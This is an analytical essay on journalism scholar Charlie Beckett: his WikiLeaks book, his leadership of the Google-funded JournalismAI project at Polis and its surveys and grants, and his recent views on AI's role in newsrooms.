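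*WikiLeaks: News in the Networked Era* came out in January 2012. The library record credits it to "Charlie Beckett with James Ball" (Beckett and Ball, 2012). Ball had worked at WikiLeaks and then moved to the *Guardian*. Wiley-VCH's page for the book advertises a combination of "inside knowledge" and media research, and the inside knowledge was presumably Ball's. Emily Bell, who had run the *Guardian*'s digital operation, wrote the preface. The *Guardian* was one of WikiLeaks' main partners and fell out with Assange, so two of the book's three contributors had a connection to one side of a quarrel it describes.

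WikiLeaks at first put documents on its own site for anyone to use. In July 2010 it gave the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* early access to tens of thousands of American military reports from Afghanistan, and the three publications found and checked the stories. Leaks about the war in Iraq and from American embassies followed that autumn. The book's second chapter follows this order, with a section on collaboration over the Afghan logs and then one on the Iraq logs entitled "collaboration under stress". Beckett wrote in a post that this was the largest leak of confidential information in the history of journalism. The documents did not carry the highest security classification, but they offered detailed evidence for a critique of American military action and foreign policy.

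Beckett counts WikiLeaks as journalism. In a Polis post about the book, he calls it the most challenging journalism phenomenon of the digital era, compares its stories with Watergate and ranks its model with the invention of blogging. The Watergate comparison shows that the material was important, but a source can leak important material without being a journalist. Jarvis's principle that journalism is an act anyone can commit gives Beckett a better reason, since it would count choosing, preparing and publishing documents in the public interest as journalism.

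In *Crawford on WikiLeaks*, which introduces his review for the LSE, the former British diplomat Charles Crawford (2012) called the book "fascinating but uneven" and described WikiLeaks as a business based on stealing and selling other people's information. He objected most to a passage on Kenya. By his account, the book reports that WikiLeaks' publication of documents about corruption there led to riots in 2007 in which 1,300 people died, then comments that Assange was willing to accept "some incidental harm" for the sake of transparency. Crawford imagined the outcry if a Western politician had spoken of 1,300 deaths in that way.

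The sentence Crawford quotes describes Assange's calculation without endorsing it, but "incidental harm" is a poor phrase for so many deaths, and he was right to pick it out. The causal claim is also doubtful. Beckett's openDemocracy article had linked the same violence to the disputed election, without mentioning WikiLeaks.

An academic reviewer called the book an "enthralling read" but pointed out that it was not a work of theory. Beckett agreed in the same Polis post and said that he and Ball had cared more about what WikiLeaks meant for journalism than for media theory.

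Still, the WikiLeaks case is a hard test of Beckett's existing theory. The Afghan logs, like the Fort Myers data, were too big for the people who obtained them to handle alone. The Florida newspaper had shared the work on its data with the public, whereas in 2010 WikiLeaks, an outside group, shared the work with newspapers, which chose what their readers should see first. Professionals were again the final storytellers, as Usher had said, but they no longer decided who took part or on what terms.

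WikiLeaks fits less well with the openness that Beckett had made central to networked journalism, because it demanded transparency from governments while keeping its own work secret. The argument of *SuperMedia* relied on bloggers policing one another and on a network making its members more responsible. WikiLeaks tried to stay out of reach of the law, and Crawford quotes a remark in the WikiLeaks book that this brought it a "liberating degree of ethical and moral flexibility". A newspaper that worked with WikiLeaks had to take responsibility for material from a partner it could not control.

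*Wikileaks and the New News*, an article in Rhodes Journalism Review, acknowledges the difficulty that WikiLeaks is "not interested in shared production" and suggests that a site for whistleblowers may have to be secretive. WikiLeaks can still give other networks the data for a public discussion. On this view, a network can be open as a whole even if some of its members are secretive. This preserves the theory but abandons the promise in *SuperMedia* that sharing the process would let the public see how journalists make the news.

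## How Beckett came to lead JournalismAI and what the project does

By 2019, investigative reporters were using AI to search large document leaks, and other journalists were using it to personalise content or write very simple stories. JournalismAI, the Polis project that Beckett has led from the beginning, started with a survey of these uses. It has since trained journalists and helped newsrooms build their own tools, with money from Google.

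### A partnership with Google

Google announced the project on 7 December 2018. Cooke (2018), in *GNI Innovation Forum*, wrote that the Google News Initiative, the company's programme to support news organisations, was partnering with Polis "to create Journalism AI". He promised a global survey, a handbook of good practice and free online training. The December announcement probably explains why sources give different starting dates. JournalismAI dates its launch to 2019, but the LSE wrote in an announcement that it had been at work "since 2018", and Beckett (2024), in *What have we learnt about generative AI and journalism*, counted six years.

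Cooke does not say whose idea it was. Beckett told the interviewer for *A.I. adoption in media* (2020) that Polis had "received a subsidy from the lovely people at Google", which allowed it to do the survey. His account does not show whether Polis or Google made the first approach.

The first team was small. Mattia Peretti managed the project, Fabio Chiusi was lead researcher, and Beckett wrote the report. Peretti came from the European Journalism Centre, according to LSE's *Mattia Peretti*. In the acknowledgments to *New powers, new responsibilities* (2019), Beckett also thanks two Google AI researchers, Cong Yu and Moustapha Cisse, for technical help in designing the research.

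"Director" is therefore the better word for Beckett, and it is the title JournalismAI gives him. Calling him the founder would credit him alone with a project that Google and Polis set up together. The International Press Institute has billed him as "Founding Director, Polis, JournalismAI", which is fair if it means that he was the first director.

Beckett has never fully explained why a think-tank with such wide interests chose to focus on AI. In the 2020 interview he called AI the latest wave of the technologies he had been exploring since he left television, "all the stuff I couldn't do when I was a journalist". Money and timing probably mattered too. Google was offering to pay for work on one subject, and the Truth, Trust and Technology Commission had published its final report the month before the announcement.

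In his essay for the media department's anniversary, Beckett argued that the narrower subject had given Polis a wider reach. By 2023 his colleagues in London, Berlin, Bangalore, South America and the Middle East were working with thousands of journalists from more than 100 countries.

### The surveys of 2019 and 2023

For the first survey, Polis sent questions to news organisations and encouraged each to answer as a group drawn from several departments. The team also drew on interviews, workshops and conversations at conferences. Beckett acknowledged that the sample leaned towards richer organisations in Europe and the United States and consisted mostly of "digital early adopters". Only 8 per cent of participants worked in editorial departments, compared with 23 per cent in leadership and 21 per cent in innovation.

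The second survey, Beckett and Yaseen's *Generating Change*, ran from April to July 2023, when newsrooms were first trying out generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. ETV Bharat reports the survey's figures for each stage of news work.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 71 | 105 |
| Countries | 32 | 46 |
| People who contributed | 116 | More than 120 |
| Use AI to gather news | Just under half | 75% |
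| Use AI to produce news | Two-thirds | 90% |
| Use AI to distribute news | Just over half | 80% |
| Have an AI strategy | Just over a third | About a third, including those still developing one |
| Feel ready for AI | About half | About a third |

The table may not show a real trend in use or confidence, because only 16 organisations took part both times, and in 2023 the team deliberately looked for smaller newsrooms and for more newsrooms outside Europe and North America. The lower figure for readiness may reflect this change in who answered. The rapid rise in use is harder to explain this way, since adding poorer newsrooms should have lowered the figure.

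In 2019 the main reason for using AI was to make journalists' work more efficient, which 68 per cent of replies mentioned. The biggest obstacles were money (27 per cent), lack of skills and resistance from staff (24 per cent each). Four years later about 85 per cent of organisations had at least experimented with generative AI, and 73 per cent thought it offered new opportunities, according to LSE's *Nearly three quarters of news organisations believe generative AI presents new opportunities* (2023). Almost half were unsure whether it also brought new challenges, which is surprising because the software can write fluent false stories, and suggests that they were asked early in the technology's spread.

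Both surveys are now out of date. For *AI Adoption by UK Journalists*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher surveyed only journalists in the UK, which is a better way to learn what ordinary reporters do than asking the managers and technologists who dominated the 2019 sample.

In 2019 a broadcaster told the researchers that it would love to answer its audience's spoken questions from its own archive, without depending on Google or Amazon, but that this was "not doable at this time". In December 2026 Beckett could point to Ask Sky, a Sky News tool that answers questions from the broadcaster's archive and reporting. Independence from technology companies is harder to achieve, because few news organisations can afford to train a large AI model themselves.

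### Training and grants

JournalismAI's first big success was a one-hour course on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples. Polis made it with the Belgian broadcaster VRT. By December 2020 more than 62,000 journalists had taken it, according to Google's *When newsrooms collaborate with AI*, while about 4,000 people had downloaded the survey report.

The same year, more than 40 journalists from organisations including Reuters, the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* formed groups to work on shared problems, such as how to make coverage more diverse or earn more from subscriptions. Beckett expected them to produce prototypes, or ideas for prototypes, not finished tools. He had been recommending this kind of collaboration since 2008, except that newsrooms were now sharing the work with each other instead of with the public.

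In 2026 the project's programmes were the Discovery Lab, Strategy Lab, Skills Lab, Innovation Challenge and Connect, according to JournalismAI's *Festival 2026*. The project's festival is a two-day event in London in November, with selected sessions free online. Tshepo Tshabalala manages the team. He is a former business journalist who came from a media laboratory at Wits University in South Africa.

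The Innovation Challenge involves the most money. In the first round, 35 news organisations in 22 countries each received $50,000 or $250,000, according to JournalismAI's *2024 Innovation Challenge*. The grants totalled at least $1.75 million, several times what Polis had when it opened.

More than 700 organisations applied. A selection committee ranked 303 of the applications on criteria such as novelty, feasibility and likely impact before choosing the winners. The second round was even more competitive, with 12 winners from 372 applications, according to JournalismAI's *Meet 12 publishers awarded AI innovation grants*. Each winner had nine months to build a prototype, make it part of the newsroom's routine and write up what happened.

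Digitalhaus Franken, a German company, worked on churn, the loss of paying customers. Such software generally looks for habits that often precede a cancellation, such as fewer visits, so that staff can contact a reader who seems about to leave. The project fell under the first round's theme of growing subscriptions and other revenue. JournalismAI published a case study in German at the end of the project, in June 2025. Other winners built a chatbot to explain economics in Spanish and a "truth tool" for Native communities.

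To test a churn tool properly, a publisher has to check whether fewer readers cancel than in a similar group that nobody contacted. Grantees write their own case studies, and a publisher that has just spent a large grant has little reason to dwell on failure. Outside observers could help. The Reuters Institute's *JournalismAI Festival 2025* (2025) sensibly concluded from the projects on show that a newsroom should find one narrow gap and fill it. But the institute also describes Polis as "our friends", so it is not a very independent observer.

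### Google's money and the project's independence

Google sells AI tools, competes with publishers for advertising and strongly influences whether readers find their work. A project that depends on Google's money might hesitate to tell a newsroom to avoid the company's products, or to avoid AI altogether. Google paid for both surveys, its researchers helped to design the first, and Beckett presented the results of each on the company's blog, in *Why newsrooms should pay attention to AI* (2019) and *How AI is generating change in newsrooms worldwide*.

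Google has backed other sources of advice besides JournalismAI. It supported the website that interviewed Beckett in 2020 and a scheme in which 16 publishers developed AI products for readers, described in FT Strategies' *Overview and analysis of the AI Launchpad Programme 2024*. A newsroom that compares several guides to AI may be comparing several that Google helped to pay for. Open Society Foundations' *AI in Journalism Challenge 2023. Final Report* (2024), however, describes a similar programme that a charitable foundation funded.

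Polis has some safeguards. The 2019 report opens its section on technology companies with a declaration of interest, and Beckett takes sole editorial responsibility for the text. An independent panel selects the grant recipients, although JournalismAI's staff also take part.

He also printed hostile comments. One respondent accused Facebook and Google of "stealing eyeball time and advertising income". Another explained that once a newsroom has built a company's cloud software deep into its own systems, it finds switching to a competitor difficult. In 2023 respondents again complained about the companies' power and secrecy. Google had reason to expect some criticism, because it announced the partnership weeks after Beckett's commission had proposed a levy on search advertising, the company's main business. (A company facing such proposals may also want friends in universities.)

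So the reports show little sign that Google's money has kept out criticism of the company. The money is more likely to affect the project's choice of questions. The surveys focus much more on how to adopt AI than on whether to, and in the preface to *Generating Change* Beckett calls it "vital to learn and engage with this technology".

The change in the grants' focus should worry a journalism think-tank. Fighting misinformation was one of three themes in the first round. The call for the second round, which Opportunities for Africans (2025) reposted, told applicants to use AI to understand audiences and increase revenue, and not to focus on tools for newsgathering, fact-checking, detecting misinformation or original journalism. Beckett explained that "for great journalism to thrive it needs revenue". That is true, and many publishers are desperate for revenue, but his explanation leaves out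 the part of the work that is hardest to sell. According to LSE, JournalismAI designed the programme, so the restriction may have been its own choice and not Google's.

Beckett gave his best answer to the objection in 2020, when he said that drug companies and financial firms can spend enormous sums on developing AI and the news industry cannot, so it should work with the technology companies, "love them or loathe them". This is a good argument for taking the money, but it doesn't show that the recipient can judge the donor freely. Carleton University's *Journalism and AI* quotes him as saying that news has "always been subsidized", although he was talking about the economics of news in general.

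Beckett overstated his independence when Ariane Bernard interviewed him about generative AI for the news publishers' association INMA. He told her that he could discuss the subject "without a personal stake" because he was repeating what other people had said to him. Although he is not selling software, as Bernard had pointed out, he does have a stake, because the project he directs relies on an AI company for its funding.

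### The 2026 book and Beckett's recent views

Routledge published Beckett's third book, *Reimagining Journalism in the AI Era* (2026), in October. Its 206 pages cover how newsrooms use and manage AI, the ethical and editorial risks, and "Inequalities and Power". According to the publisher's description on Agenda Bookshop's site, the book makes a case for "a cautious but pragmatic approach to adoption". The shop lists the hardback at €192.20, which is expensive for the small newsrooms that JournalismAI wants to help.

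Beckett has been concerned about unequal access to AI for years. In 2019 small newsrooms already feared falling behind. In Columbia Journalism Review's *A snapshot of how global newsrooms use AI*, Beckett said his interest in these inequalities was one reason for changing the 2023 sample, and he and Yaseen added a chapter on the obstacles of language, infrastructure and politics in poorer countries. He was more hopeful in *Journalism and AI in an age of doubt* (Beckett, 2025), where he praised small specialist and very local publishers, many of them in poorer countries, for their inventive uses of AI. The grants have not always matched this concern. In the Middle East and Africa, only publishers in Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates could apply for the second round.

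Beckett's caution about AI is mostly about journalism and the information people receive. When he asked in 2025 whether AI was an "existential threat", he meant a threat to journalists, and he said it would take away attention, add competition and help "horrible people" do bad journalism. On wider dangers, he and Yaseen wrote in 2023 that "more extreme dystopian critiques" and marketing hype had distracted from a proper debate about immediate concerns, but they did not say which critiques they meant. Regulation came up when Beckett spoke to the Association of European Journalists in London on 1 December 2026, but Worsfold (2026), in *Journalism and AI*, does not attribute any view on it to him.

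In The AI and Journalism Q&A's *Charlie Beckett on AI and the Future of Journalism* (2026), Beckett said it distressed him to hear good journalists refuse to touch AI, because they had the most to gain. In his view, AI can help an investigative reporter get through data, monitor sources and summarize complicated documents, but it cannot supply curiosity, intuition or time spent out talking to people.

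Routine work is the most exposed to AI, and Beckett thinks there is far more of it than journalists like to admit. Much daily news work consists of checking something or rewriting a press release or another outlet's story. AI will do that faster, he said, and "might well be more reliable and accurate than you". In an ideal newsroom, he said, the people who used to do this work would then have time for better journalism. But an owner short of money could just as easily cut their jobs.

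When asked whether using generative AI is cheating, Beckett compared it to printing news agency copy without telling readers. He cares whether the result is reliable and adds something. The comparison is too favourable to AI, because an agency employs reporters and editors who have to answer for their mistakes.

Dominic Ponsford, editor-in-chief of Press Gazette, spoke alongside Beckett at the December meeting and was more worried about AI's effect on copy. He agreed that it could take over repetitive tasks, but warned that journalists who let it write for them would all sound the same, as he had seen in articles people submitted to him. He also said a Press Gazette investigation had found more than 1,000 articles based on what it considered imaginary material. One supposed psychotherapist, who Press Gazette concluded did not exist, had been answering journalists' requests within seconds,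 on almost any subject, and publications had quoted her hundreds of times.

Ponsford said that these cases "all begin with press releases". This is awkward for Beckett, who thinks AI rewrites press releases well. An AI system may accurately summarise an invented expert's quotes, and a newsroom that has automated the rewriting has removed the person most likely to question who the expert is. Part of Ponsford's remedy is another AI tool, built by Press Gazette, which checks incoming text and photographs for signs of machine generation. An editor still has to decide what to do about its warnings.

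Beckett also worries about how beginners will learn. He told the meeting that people learn to write only by writing, and that AI will probably produce most of the basic stories beginners used to practise on. He started on that kind of work himself at the South London Press. If AI takes it over, newsrooms will need another way to train investigative reporters, who he says have the most to gain from AI.
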